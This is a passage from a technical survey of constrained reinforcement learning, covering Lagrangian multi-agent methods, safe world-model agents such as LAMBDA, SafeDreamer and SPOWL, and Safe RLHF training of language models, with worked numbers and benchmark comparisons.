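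The algorithm corrects only the reward. It still computes the second agent's cost advantages as if the first agent behaved as before, so the second robot's update at the doorway would still be based on collisions in 2 percent of approaches. The safeguards are that PPO's steps are small and that the next batch will contain the extra collisions.

### Does the multiplier start from zero?

Each agent adjusts its multipliers by

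λ ← max(0, λ + α[(1 − γ)(V̄_C − d) + Δ_C]),

where V̄_C is the cost critic's average prediction, d is the limit and Δ_C is the estimated change in cost from the agent's update so far. The rule uses the critic instead of measured costs, so λ inherits the critic's errors.

In the printed algorithm, every λ returns to zero at the start of its agent's turn. The published settings are α = 0.001 and γ = 0.99. With costs of 0 or 1 per step, the discounted cost is at most 100, so the first term adds at most 0.001 per pass. Unless Δ_C is large, λ ends the turn at 0.005 or less, whereas in the earlier driving example it had to reach 2. An ordinary multiplier reaches such values by adding up violations over many iterations, which this one can't do because it restarts from zero each turn.

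If followed literally, the printed order of steps would make the actor ignore cost completely, because it computes the penalized advantage once, while λ is zero, and then uses it for all five passes. The results rule this out, since HAPPO, which uses the same sequential updates without constraints, had high costs on the same tasks and MAPPO-Lagrangian did not.

The paper's table of settings lists a "Lagrangian coef" of 0.78, which looks like a starting value for λ and contradicts the zero. The method is an ordinary learned multiplier if λ carries over between iterations, but it is close to a fixed penalty if λ returns to 0.78 at every turn, because λ can barely change before the next reset.

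Later papers handle the multiplier in different ways. The MAPPO-Lagrangian baseline in *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) resets its multipliers at each agent's turn. Das, Paternain and colleagues developed a method for agents with individual rewards. The agents solve a game at the current multiplier, simulate its outcome, and then update the multiplier from the accumulated experience. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits MAPPO-Lagrangian with avoiding sensitivity to the initial multiplier. That is plausible if the multiplier carries over between turns, but if it resets, its initial value matters at every turn.

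### MACPO and its guarantee

MACPO updates the agents one at a time, each with a CPO step. It applies the same correction to the reward advantage and, on the MuJoCo robots, caps the average KL divergence at 0.0065. MAPPO-Lagrangian is easier to implement and, according to the review, takes less computing time on most of the challenging tasks.

Gu and colleagues state that both methods guarantee rising reward and satisfied constraints at every iteration. Their proof covers an idealized procedure with exact advantages, which keeps a team safe only if it starts out safe. It bounds an agent's new cost by

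old cost + predicted change from its own update + ν × (sum of all agents' KL divergences),

where ν is 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the agent's largest cost advantage. The teammates' updates enter only through the last term. With γ = 0.99, ν is 39,600 times the largest cost advantage. A single teammate that moves by 0.0065 therefore loosens the bound by 257 times that advantage, which makes the guarantee meaningless at practical step sizes. The 2023 journal version, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Control*, more modestly calls the two algorithms approximations to the theoretical solution.

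### One robot divided among several agents

Gu and colleagues tested the algorithms on simulated MuJoCo robots whose joints they divided among agents. In "2x4 Ant", for example, two agents control four joints each. The ant walks along a corridor and incurs a cost of 1 on every step in which it is within 1.8 meters of a wall or has toppled over. HalfCheetah, a running robot, must stay 9 meters away from moving bombs. MACPO's cost limits were 0.2 for the ant and 5 for HalfCheetah. If these apply to discounted costs, as in the paper's formulation, they allow about 2 and 50 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode when the cost is evenly spread.

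Over five seeds, both methods started with unsafe policies and quickly brought the cost to about zero. MACPO's cost fell more steadily, while MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward. Neither exceeded HAPPO's reward on any task. MAPPO-Lagrangian beat unconstrained MAPPO on the harder ant tasks, probably largely because it shares HAPPO's sequential updates and because toppling counts as a cost. The paper shows returns and costs only as curves.

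The paper's code repository, *Multi Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, shows both algorithms on a corridor with folded walls and labels the MAPPO-Lagrangian demonstration unsafe and the MACPO one safe, although the paper reports that both learned to satisfy the constraint on that task. One clip is weak evidence, particularly since the limit was 10 and a policy can meet it with some unsafe steps.

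SafePO's developers later published results for both algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym in which the divided robots have a speed limit. Each cell below gives the return as a fraction of MAPPO's, followed by the cost as a multiple of its limit.

| Task | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MACPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2 agents | 0.57, 0.00 | 0.51, 0.14 |
| Ant, 4 agents | 0.50, 0.00 | 0.50, 0.01 |
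| HalfCheetah, 2 agents | 0.35, 0.01 | 0.49, 1.28 |
| HalfCheetah, 6 agents | 0.28, 0.02 | 0.36, 0.37 |
| Hopper, 3 agents | 0.47, 0.00 | 0.22, 1.03 |
| Humanoid, 2 agents | 0.54, 0.84 | 0.53, 1.30 |
| Walker2d, 2 agents | 0.60, 0.01 | 0.27, 1.21 |

MAPPO-Lagrangian met the limit on all seven tasks and MACPO on three, which resembles the Safety Gym results, where Lagrangian methods also met the limit more reliably than CPO. But on six of the seven tasks, MAPPO-Lagrangian incurred almost none of the cost that the limit allowed. On HalfCheetah with six agents, MACPO earned a higher return and still met the limit, so MAPPO-Lagrangian gave up return there to keep its cost lower than the constraint required.

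These tasks provide little evidence about agents with separate costs. A robot has one speed and one distance to the wall, and the cost formulas of Gu and colleagues have no terms that differ between agents, so every agent in effect receives the same team cost.

### When the limit is zero collisions

Designers of drone teams usually want no collisions at all, so the cost limit is zero and λ can only rise, as in the single-agent tests with that limit. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, add that the cost term's gradient grows in proportion to λ, which makes training unstable. This objection assumes that λ carries over from one turn to the next. If λ resets at every turn, it can't grow without limit, and the penalty is more likely to be too weak than too strong.

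Their alternative, Def-MARL, has no multiplier. It sets a budget z for the task cost J, such as the time to reach a goal, and trains a policy to minimize

max(h, J − z),

where h is the worst safety violation, negative if the agents stay clear of danger. Suppose a fast policy has J = 10 and h = 0.2, and a careful one has J = 14 and h = −0.1. With z = 10 they score 0.2 and 4, so training picks the fast policy, but a score above zero means that this budget can't be met safely. With z = 14 they score 0.2 and 0, and the careful policy wins. The agents look for the smallest z with a score of zero or less. Changing z shifts the objective without scaling its gradient. The agents are trained together, but each can carry out the search for z itself when the team is deployed.

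Two months earlier, the same group had taken a different approach in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025). Their method learns a barrier function B, which is zero or negative in safe states, and limits how fast B may rise. For example, if B may rise by at most a tenth of its remaining distance to zero in each step, a team at B = −1 may go no higher than −0.9 in the next step. Training improves the policy's task performance where this condition holds and otherwise reduces the violation.

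Zhang and colleagues report that Def-MARL was as safe as the most cautious baselines on eight simulated tasks and performed as well as the most aggressive ones. The barrier method had a safety rate near 100 percent. Def-MARL and the barrier method each used one group of settings throughout, a practical advantage over the baselines, which needed different settings for different environments. Def-MARL also completed two tasks on real Crazyflie drones with 100 percent safety and success, but those tests compared it with conventional planning controllers, so they don't show that it outperforms MAPPO-Lagrangian.

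Zero collisions is a fair requirement, but a designer who wanted to keep MAPPO-Lagrangian could instead count the steps in which two drones come within some margin of colliding, and allow a few per episode. The multiplier λ could then fall as well as rise. Tests with a limit of zero don't show how MAPPO-Lagrangian would compare with the newer methods under this near-miss limit.

### Who pays for a shared cost?

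Suppose three robots push a package and one of them steers it into an obstacle. The joint action has a reward advantage of 9 and a cost advantage of 6, and λ is 2. If every robot receives the team's full cost, each has a combined advantage of 9 − 2 × 6 = −3. All three learn to push less, including the two that were pushing correctly. Over many episodes the undeserved penalty on those two averages out, because they also push that way when nothing goes wrong. But the signal is noisy, and the team may stop making progress before it has learned which robot should change.

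SafeDiSTL divides the team's cost among the robots in proportion to how strongly each one's action affected the episode's safety margin. It measures this effect by differentiating the margin through the simulator. The team incurs a cost only when the episode's worst violation so far gets worse. With shares of 80, 10 and 10 percent, and the same average cost of 6 per robot, the robots' costs would be 14.4, 1.8 and 1.8. If these shares carried over directly to the advantages, the combined values would be −19.8 for the first robot and 5.4 for the others, so only the first would change course. The multiplier still depends on the team's undivided cost.

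Zheng and colleagues tested this on three tasks with six seeds each. In transport, three robots push a package past an obstacle. In navigation, four agents pass through gaps while staying close enough to communicate. In traffic, six regions send vehicles through a shared center that must not become overcrowded. "Equal shares" is SafeDiSTL without the division by influence.

| Method | Transport: reached goal | Transport: no violation | Transport: both | Navigation: both | Traffic: trips, relative to MAPPO |
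|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no constraint | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% | 0.8% | 100% |
| MACPO | 0.0% | 9.1% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 47.6% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% | 32.8% | 42.5% |
| Equal shares | 0.5% | 74.4% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 78.6% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% | 43.9% | 71.4% |

MAPPO-Lagrangian did no better than unconstrained MAPPO at delivering the package safely. But its comparison with SafeDiSTL is uneven, because SafeDiSTL trains one actor network on data from all the robots, while MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO train a separate network for each. MAPPO-Lagrangian's multiplier also resets at every turn, which may explain why it violated the transport constraint so often. The reset doesn't obviously explain the traffic result, where MAPPO-Lagrangian almost eliminated overcrowding but completed the fewest trips.

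The equal-shares version is a cleaner comparison because it also uses a single actor network. In the transport task it avoided violations but almost never reached the goal, which is consistent with the idea that equal penalties discourage all the agents. Switching its multiplier's optimizer to Adam raised its rate of safe deliveries from 0.2 to 5.6 percent, so tuning explains some of the gap, but most of it remains. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL itself delivered the package safely only 3.5 percent of the time.

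In traffic, dividing the cost equally led to more completed trips than SafeDiSTL did, and the center was overcrowded for only slightly longer (0.5 percent of MAPPO's time, against 0.3). Dividing the cost according to influence therefore doesn't always help. It also takes into account how much an action changed the safety margin but not whether the margin grew or shrank, a weakness that Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. A robot that pulls hard to keep the package away from the obstacle can therefore receive the largest share of the cost.

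## Agents that learn a world model, since 2022

An agent can also learn a model of its environment and practice inside it, where collisions do no damage. In *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021) matched the performance of model-free methods, which learn only from steps in the environment itself, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples on simulated walking robots. Their agent kept to its constraints about as well. They also noted that enforcing a constraint requires accurate cost estimates, while a model's errors accumulate with every step it predicts, a difficulty that later work shares.

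### How an imagined episode works

A latent world model is a set of networks trained on stored experience. An encoder compresses each observation, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers called the latent state. A dynamics network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Other networks predict the reward and cost of each step. The policy can then train without the real environment, by choosing an action, receiving a predicted state and choosing again.

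Imagined episodes are usually short, often 15 decisions, because the model's errors accumulate. A cost critic estimates the costs that would follow the last imagined step. Suppose the model predicts costs of 0, 0 and 1 for three steps, and the critic predicts a further 4 after that. With γ = 0.99, the imagined cost is 0.98 + 3.88 = 4.86. The actor maximizes the imagined return minus λ times this cost.

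An agent can update the multiplier λ using either the imagined cost or the cost measured in real episodes. If it uses the imagined cost, an error in the model distorts the updates to both the actor and λ, as a biased critic does in some versions of SAC-Lagrangian.

### PPO-Lagrangian inside a learned model

Jayant and Bhatnagar (2022), in *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm*, applied the idea to PPO-Lagrangian without images or compression. Eight networks learn to predict the robot's next state, and one of them, chosen at random, generates each step of an imagined episode. PPO-Lagrangian trains the policy on these episodes as long as it keeps improving in at least four of the six most accurate networks. Then the robot collects more data on the real task.

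The imagined episodes last 80 steps and the real ones 750, so the imagined cost is too low to compare directly with the real limit of 18. Scaling the limit to 80 steps gives 1.9, or 1.3 after discounting. Jayant and Bhatnagar found that simple scaling still led to violations, so they set the imagined limit to 2 percent of the real one, which is 0.36. They attribute the need for a stricter limit to model error. Another likely reason is that imagined episodes begin where real ones do, with the robot clear of hazards. The 2 percent was tuned by hand, and lowering it reduces return as well as cost.

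On two goal tasks with extra hazards, Jayant and Bhatnagar's agent matched PPO-Lagrangian's final return after 450,000 steps, while PPO-Lagrangian needed about two million. They report that the agent converged in a quarter to a third as many steps, with about 40 percent as many hazard violations before convergence. By those figures, it had more violations per step than PPO-Lagrangian, and fewer in total only because it converged sooner.

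Jayant and Bhatnagar's method needed fewer real environment steps than PPO-Lagrangian but more computing time. Training took about six hours, while PPO-Lagrangian converged in 14 minutes. The method also failed on the four-legged Doggo, with a return of −0.69, compared with 1.63 for PPO-Lagrangian and 21.3 for unconstrained PPO. Jayant and Bhatnagar point out that a cautious agent collects less varied data, and their model's prediction error fell more slowly when the agent had to respect the constraint.

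### LAMBDA's five models

With their agent LAMBDA, As and colleagues solved the basic Doggo task from camera images. LAMBDA maintains a probability distribution over the weights of its world model. For each starting state, it draws five versions of the model, simulates 15 decisions in each, and trains on the highest predicted return and the highest predicted cost. If the five versions predict costs of 14, 16, 20, 22 and 33, LAMBDA uses 33, which exceeds a limit of 25 even though the average is 21. This optimism about reward encourages exploration, while the pessimism about cost discourages it wherever any of the five versions predicts danger.

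LAMBDA updates λ from imagined cost, with a method called the augmented Lagrangian. The multiplier step is the usual one, with step size μ, but the penalty on the actor has an additional squared term:

λ(J_C − d) + (μ/2)(J_C − d)².

As in CAL, the actor's effective weight on cost is λ + μ(J_C − d), or zero if that is negative, so the actor responds to the latest violation immediately. This weight is also the next value of λ.

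The published settings make λ surprisingly small. μ starts at 5 × 10⁻⁹ and apparently grows by a factor of 1.00001 per gradient step. A run of a million environment steps has 100,000 gradient steps, so even a constant violation of 25 would raise λ to only about 0.02. Unless the code rescales the cost, such a small λ can work only where avoiding hazards reduces the robot's return very little.

After one or two million steps, LAMBDA met the limit of 25 on all six tasks of the small Safety Gym set. Its normalized return averaged 1.53, compared with 0.11 for TRPO-Lagrangian and −0.01 for PPO-Lagrangian at the same number of steps. Most of that lead comes from Doggo, where LAMBDA's return of 5.9 normalizes to 5.4 because the unconstrained PPO used for scaling had earned only about 1.1 and had evidently not yet learned to walk. Without Doggo, LAMBDA still leads clearly, averaging 0.75 compared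 with 0.38 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.17 for PPO-Lagrangian.

LAMBDA was also no safer per training step than the two Lagrangian baselines. Its cost rate averaged 0.036, above the 0.025 that corresponds to the limit, and its normalized cost rate was slightly higher than theirs. On the basic point-robot task, it had about 34,000 unsafe steps in a million steps of training, far fewer than the 250,000 that a ten-million-step run at the limit would have.

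LAMBDA earned almost no reward on the box-pushing task because the box hid the goal from the camera. The baselines had a simulated lidar that detects objects through the box. LAMBDA solved the task once As and colleagues made the box partly transparent.

### SafeDreamer with and without a multiplier

In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) extended DreamerV3, a world-model agent with no constraint, with the aim of nearly zero cost. They built three versions that choose actions differently.

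The planning version has no multiplier. At every decision it samples 500 sequences of 15 actions and predicts the return and cost of each. It extrapolates each sequence's cost to a full episode and discards those over the limit. It then samples new sequences around the best remaining ones, repeats this process for six rounds and executes the first action of the resulting plan. If too few sequences are safe, it looks for the lowest cost instead. One unsafe step in 15 extrapolates to 67 in a 1,000-step episode, and the limit for camera tasks is 2. In those tasks the planner therefore in effect rejects any plan with a clearly predicted collision.

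A second version also plans, but it ranks the surviving sequences by return minus λ times an estimated cost, which includes the critic's estimate of cost after the 15 decisions. The PID rule sets λ from the measured cost of real episodes, but λ cannot exceed 0.1, and a violation of 1 is enough to raise it to that limit. The rule as printed also sums increases in cost when it should sum violations, so the sum never falls. If the code does the same, a first episode with a cost of 30 would keep λ at 0.1 for the rest of training.

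The third version trains an actor in imagined episodes with LAMBDA's augmented Lagrangian, updates λ using the imagined cost, and does not plan when it acts. To get closer to zero cost, Huang and colleagues compare the limit with the sum of 15 cost estimates instead of their average, so a limit of 2 allows an average estimate of only about 0.13.

On five camera tasks, after two million steps, this third version of SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as LAMBDA and incurred 94.3 percent less cost. Both had a nominal cost limit of 2, but LAMBDA's published formula averages the cost estimates, so SafeDreamer was probably training against a much stricter target. SafeDreamer also had a newer world model. The result shows that an agent learning from images can reach nearly zero cost, but the comparison doesn't isolate which change was responsible.

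Planning and acting directly suited different tasks. The planning version earned more reward among moving obstacles, where up-to-date predictions help. In the pushing task, the trained actor learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push quickly, a strategy the planners had difficulty finding.

### SPOWL and the comparison at five million steps

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) introduced SPOWL, an agent that combines a planner with a Lagrangian actor. The actor trains with an augmented Lagrangian and a limit of 0.1 on the critic's predicted cost. The planner looks three steps ahead and has no fixed cost limit. It accepts plans whose return is at least the average for the actor's own plans and whose cost is at most the average for those plans. The robot executes the planned action if it is no worse than the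 actor's on both reward and cost, according to the critics' estimates, and otherwise executes the actor's action.

Latyshev and colleagues compared the agents on Safety-Gymnasium, using lidar and body sensors instead of images. SPOWL builds on TD-MPC2, an unconstrained agent. Each cell gives the return and then the episodic cost.

| Task | SPOWL | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer | PPO-Lagrangian, limit 25 | PPO-Lagrangian, limit 2 |
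|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal, level 1 | 26.9, 1.5 | 27.5, 52.3 | 12.0, 10.3 | 14.5, 19.7 | 8.5, 13.5 |
| Point, Goal, level 2 | 13.7, 4.8 | 27.4, 179.0 | 5.2, 0 | 2.0, 33.7 | 1.8, 35.9 |
| Point, Push, level 1 | 18.7, 1.8 | 20.8, 34.2 | 12.5, 7.3 | 4.4, 24.2 | 1.5, 33.5 |
| Point, Button, level 1 | 10.0, 5.4 | 33.4, 103.3 | 0.1, 0.3 | 3.7, 33.6 | 0.2, 43.7 |
| Car, Goal, level 1 | 31.3, 1.0 | 34.8, 51.2 | 6.6, 0 | 18.4, 30.5 | 3.5, 7.5 |
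| Doggo, Goal, level 1 | 19.0, 0.3 | 27.9, 72.6 | 1.1, 0 | 0, 21.8 | 0, 0 |
| Ant, Goal, level 1 | 38.9, 2.0 | 61.0, 70.9 | 0.2, 0 | 5.1, 23.6 | 0.2, 0 |

SPOWL earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on every task and had a lower cost on nearly all of them. Tightening PPO-Lagrangian's cost limit did not produce a similar policy, and on three tasks a limit of 2 led to a higher final cost than a limit of 25.

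SPOWL was also safer during training on the basic point-robot task. It took about 13 unsafe steps per thousand, compared with 36 for PPO-Lagrangian at the limit of 25. Unlike the LAMBDA figures, these include a long period after the agent had learned to avoid hazards. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that SPOWL can still violate constraints early in training.

PPO-Lagrangian is a weak baseline at five million steps. On the basic point-robot task in OmniSafe's benchmark, SAC-Lagrangian, a good off-policy method, reached a return of 21.5 in only three million steps. SPOWL's return of 26.9 is 86 percent above PPO-Lagrangian's but only about 25 percent above SAC-Lagrangian's, though SPOWL's cost is far lower. Latyshev and colleagues did not test SAC-Lagrangian.

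SafeDreamer's scores also call for caution. Huang and colleagues reported that it matched DreamerV3's return on two of the point-robot tasks at nearly zero cost. For tasks without images, they changed the sensor data to make it easier to model, which may partly explain why Latyshev and colleagues got different results. The Ant score is weak evidence about the method, because the software needs episodes longer than 16 steps and the ant can fail sooner. Latyshev and colleagues also write that the model-free algorithms learned the Doggo task while SafeDreamer stagnated, but their table lists a return of zero for all the model-free algorithms on that task.

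Saving training steps matters less when the simulator is fast. *CRAX* (2026) trained PPO-Lagrangian for 500 million steps, and PPO-Lagrangian was the benchmark's only model-free baseline to meet every cost limit on the two harder levels.

### Is it the model or the multiplier?

Most of the return seems to come from the model. When As and colleagues removed the cost term from LAMBDA's actor, it earned about the same return on three of the six tasks but no longer satisfied the constraints. The result was similar in a racing game with a cost for skidding, where SafeDreamer earned a return of 763 at a cost of 0.04 and DreamerV3 earned 775 at a cost of 580. The constraint removed nearly all the skidding and reduced the return by less than 2 percent. On a harder track with barriers, it cut the cost from 56.4 to 0.43 but reduced the return by a fifth.

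However, an agent can satisfy a constraint without a multiplier. SafeDreamer's planning version also came close to zero cost, using only a filter on predicted cost. Nor can a multiplier make up for a poor model. When Huang and colleagues stopped training SafeDreamer's world model to reconstruct its observations, the cost failed to fall. Adding reconstruction to SPOWL did not improve safety and lowered the return. A plausible reason for the difference is that SafeDreamer worked from images, where the latent state can omit a small hazard unless the model has to reconstruct it, while SPOWL's sensors detect hazards directly.

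Critics also matter. LAMBDA did considerably worse when As and colleagues replaced its actor with a planner that used the same kind of world model but had no critics. LAMBDA typically turned the robot until a goal came into view, whereas the planner's horizon was apparently too short to include the benefit of turning.

It is less clear how much the imagined episodes add. Safe SLAC, the SAC-Lagrangian agent of Hogewind and colleagues, learns a latent state but trains its policy on real transitions. Huang and colleagues describe its performance on camera tasks as comparable to LAMBDA's. Much of LAMBDA's advantage over PPO-Lagrangian may therefore come from compressing observations and reusing old data.

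None of these studies replaced the learned λ with a fixed weight in the same world model, so they don't show that adapting λ is necessary. λ appears to be small in LAMBDA and in SafeDreamer's second version, so a small fixed weight might have done nearly as well on these tasks.

### When the model has seen too few accidents

A world model learns about cost from unsafe steps, which become rarer as the policy improves. If 2 steps in 1,000 are unsafe, a network that always predicts zero cost is right 99.8 percent of the time. Training then pushes the actor toward states where the network fails to predict a hazard, as it does when a cost critic predicts too little, and only real experience can correct the error. LAMBDA trains on about 12 million imagined steps for every real episode of 1,000 steps, so its actor can learn to exploit an error well before the robot encounters it.

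Each method has its own protection against this.

| Method | Cost that updates λ | Protection against predicting too little cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jayant and Bhatnagar | Imagined | Much stricter limit |
| LAMBDA | Imagined | Highest cost from five models; extra weight on unsafe examples |
| SafeDreamer, planning with λ | Measured | Real costs raise λ; critic looks beyond the plan |
| SafeDreamer, trained actor | Imagined | Limit applies to a sum of estimates |
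| SPOWL | Imagined | Highest cost from several networks when planning; actor as a fallback |

LAMBDA uses the highest reward and cost values from its five models, which makes it optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. In the only test of this pessimism, As and colleagues averaged the models instead. The policies were less safe and earned less reward, and the agent failed the button task. Because averaging also removed the optimism about reward, the benefit of pessimism alone is unknown. SPOWL's test separates the two effects better. For training the cost critics, the average of several estimates worked best, while the lowest led to dangerous violations and the highest made the policy worse.

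Disagreement between models, like disagreement between CAL's critics, does not reveal an error they all share. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds a penalty for uncertainty to the predicted cost and uses real costs to adjust the penalty's weight. This weight resembles a Lagrange multiplier, but it controls how cautious the agent is about its model instead of how much cost matters relative to reward.

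Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, dropped the multiplier. Their agent, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy already known to be safe, for example from a simulator. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if it takes the action and then follows the cautious policy. If the total exceeds the limit, the cautious policy takes over. For example, ignoring discounting, if the limit is 25 and the cost so far is 15, the agent may proceed with an estimate of 8 but not 11. In imagined episodes, a takeover ends the episode and the agent receives only what the cautious policy is expected to earn, which gives it an incentive to find safe ways of doing better.

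Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within the limit in every training episode, which no learned multiplier guarantees. They report better safety and performance than competing methods on Safety Gym and other tasks, and they tested it on hardware. The proof assumes that the starting policy is safe and that the model's error bars contain the true dynamics in every state, including those with little data. The required penalty on uncertainty is also large. With γ = 0.99 and 16 state variables, the formula multiplies the uncertainty by 495 and by further constants, which could make the agent hand control to the cautious policy much of the time.

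Work from June 2026 extends both approaches to richer observations. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a video world model to safely train robot policies that follow written instructions. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) plans from images with a safety margin for model error. It sets the margin by conformal prediction, a statistical method based on errors measured on separate data. The margin is reliable only for situations similar to those in that data, so the method can still fail to predict a kind of accident missing from the data.

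## Language models trained with PPO-Lagrangian, since 2023

To use PPO-Lagrangian on a language model, researchers first have to learn the cost from people's judgments, because no sensor detects harmful sentences the way a simulator detects a robot entering a hazard. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) did this by extending reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and PPO trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. *BeaverTails* (2023), posted three months earlier, had reported a PPO-Lagrangian run that lowered a model's costs.

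Ordinary RLHF asks people for one overall preference, but helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a fuller answer is more helpful and a refusal is more harmless. Dai and colleagues had people rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. Annotators agreed with each other 69.0 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety, compared with 61.7 percent when they gave a single preference.

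### A cost model with a meaningful zero

The reward model learns only from comparisons. The cost model, C, also learns from the safety labels. If response y₁ is more harmful than y₂, the loss for that pair is

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The first term pushes the more harmful response above the other. The last two push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. Without them, adding 100 to every cost would not change the loss, so a cost limit would have no fixed meaning.

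### One update

An episode is one response. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. The cost is zero until the last token, when the cost model scores the whole response. A separate network, the cost critic, predicts that final score from an unfinished response, which helps PPO find the tokens responsible for it. The cost model stays fixed during PPO training and serves the same purpose as the simulator's hazard detector.

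Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. They considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. The limit d was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. The multiplier step is

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(J_C − d),

where J_C is a moving average of the cost model's scores. With α = 0.04, λ = 1, an average cost of 2 and a limit of −3, ln λ rises by 0.2 and λ becomes 1.22. At λ = 0.1, the same violation raises λ only to 0.102. The logarithm keeps λ positive, but a multiplier that has become small recovers slowly.

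PPO then maximizes the reward term minus λ times the cost term, divided by 1 + λ. (As printed, the clipping on the cost term limits changes that raise cost but not changes that lower it.)

RLHF also penalizes drift from the starting model, because a model that drifts far can find strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. If k is the log of a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the starting model, ordinary RLHF subtracts βk from the reward. Dai and colleagues subtract half of this from the reward and add half to the cost. The combined signal is then

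[r − (β/2)k − λ(c + (β/2)k)] / (1 + λ) = (r − λc)/(1 + λ) − (β/2)k,

so the drift penalty stays the same for every λ. If the whole penalty were in the reward, it would shrink to a tenth of its size at λ = 9. The "starting model" is the one from the beginning of the current round, so the model can move further away over several rounds.

### Three rounds of Beaver

The base model was a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples. In each of three rounds, Dai and colleagues collected new responses, had 70 annotators label them, trained new reward and cost models, and ran PPO. From the second round, researchers also attacked the current model and added prompts that had produced harmful answers. Dai and colleagues named the resulting models Beaver-v1, v2 and v3.

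Annotators judged 53.08 percent of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 percent of Beaver-v3's. When people compared the models' responses directly, Beaver-v3 gained 238 Elo points over Alpaca-7B for harmlessness and 364 for helpfulness, equivalent on the usual Elo scale to winning about 80 and 89 percent of comparisons. With OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 268 for harmlessness and 245 for helpfulness.

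The drop in harmful responses is large, and human evaluators measured it, so a flaw in the cost model can't explain it. But three rounds of new data and attacks also contributed to the drop. Some of the evaluation prompts came from the same attack sessions as the training prompts, so the 2.45 percent rate of harmful responses is weaker evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar attacks.

Safe RLHF tested its learned multiplier against seven fixed weights on cost (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100), using GPT-4 to compare each resulting model with Alpaca-7B. The two lowest and three highest weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than the learned multiplier. The paper plots the win rates but does not give the numbers.

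The high fixed weights may also have been at a disadvantage, because the formula for the fixed-weight reward does not divide by 1 + λ. If the drift penalty kept its usual β of 0.1, then at a weight of 100 it was about 50 times weaker relative to the rest of the objective than in Safe RLHF. At weights of 1 and 2 the difference is small or absent, so those two comparisons are better evidence for adapting λ.

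### Harmful responses under a safe average

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) object that very safe responses can make up for harmful ones, a familiar weakness of limits on average cost. For example, two responses with costs of −10 and 5 average −2.5, which meets a limit of zero. A stricter limit, such as the −3 that Dai and colleagues later used, would rule out this example but not all such cases. If 95 responses cost −10 and five cost 20, the average is −8.5, which meets both limits.

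RePO, a method from Peng and colleagues, counts only costs above zero. It trains the language model for reward alone on responses that the cost model scores as safe, and applies λ only to the others. In the two-response example, an average constraint would lower λ, while RePO raises it in proportion to (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5. RePO's λ can never fall, though it has a cap.

| Starting model | Training | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in average reward |
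|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Instruction tuning only | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The Alpaca model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost of −12.5, far below zero, yet the cost model still scored 9.4 percent of its responses as unsafe, which supports the objection. RePO's lead is more convincing in the GPT-4 column, because RePO was trained against the same cost model that produced the other safety scores. The two columns use different prompts, so the gap between them doesn't measure exploitation of the cost model. The Llama rows are a fairer comparison than the Alpaca rows, because the Alpaca model for Safe RLHF was one that Dai and colleagues had already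 released, not a new run under matched conditions.

Another weakness is that a training batch gives only an estimate of the average cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) keeps the learned multiplier but adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to the average before comparing it with the limit. Its method, HC-RLHF, then tests the finished model on held-out prompts and rejects it if an upper confidence bound on average cost exceeds the limit. With 4,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 10, a 90 percent bound is only 0.2 above the measured average. The test guards against sampling error, but a model that causes a few severe harms can still pass. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

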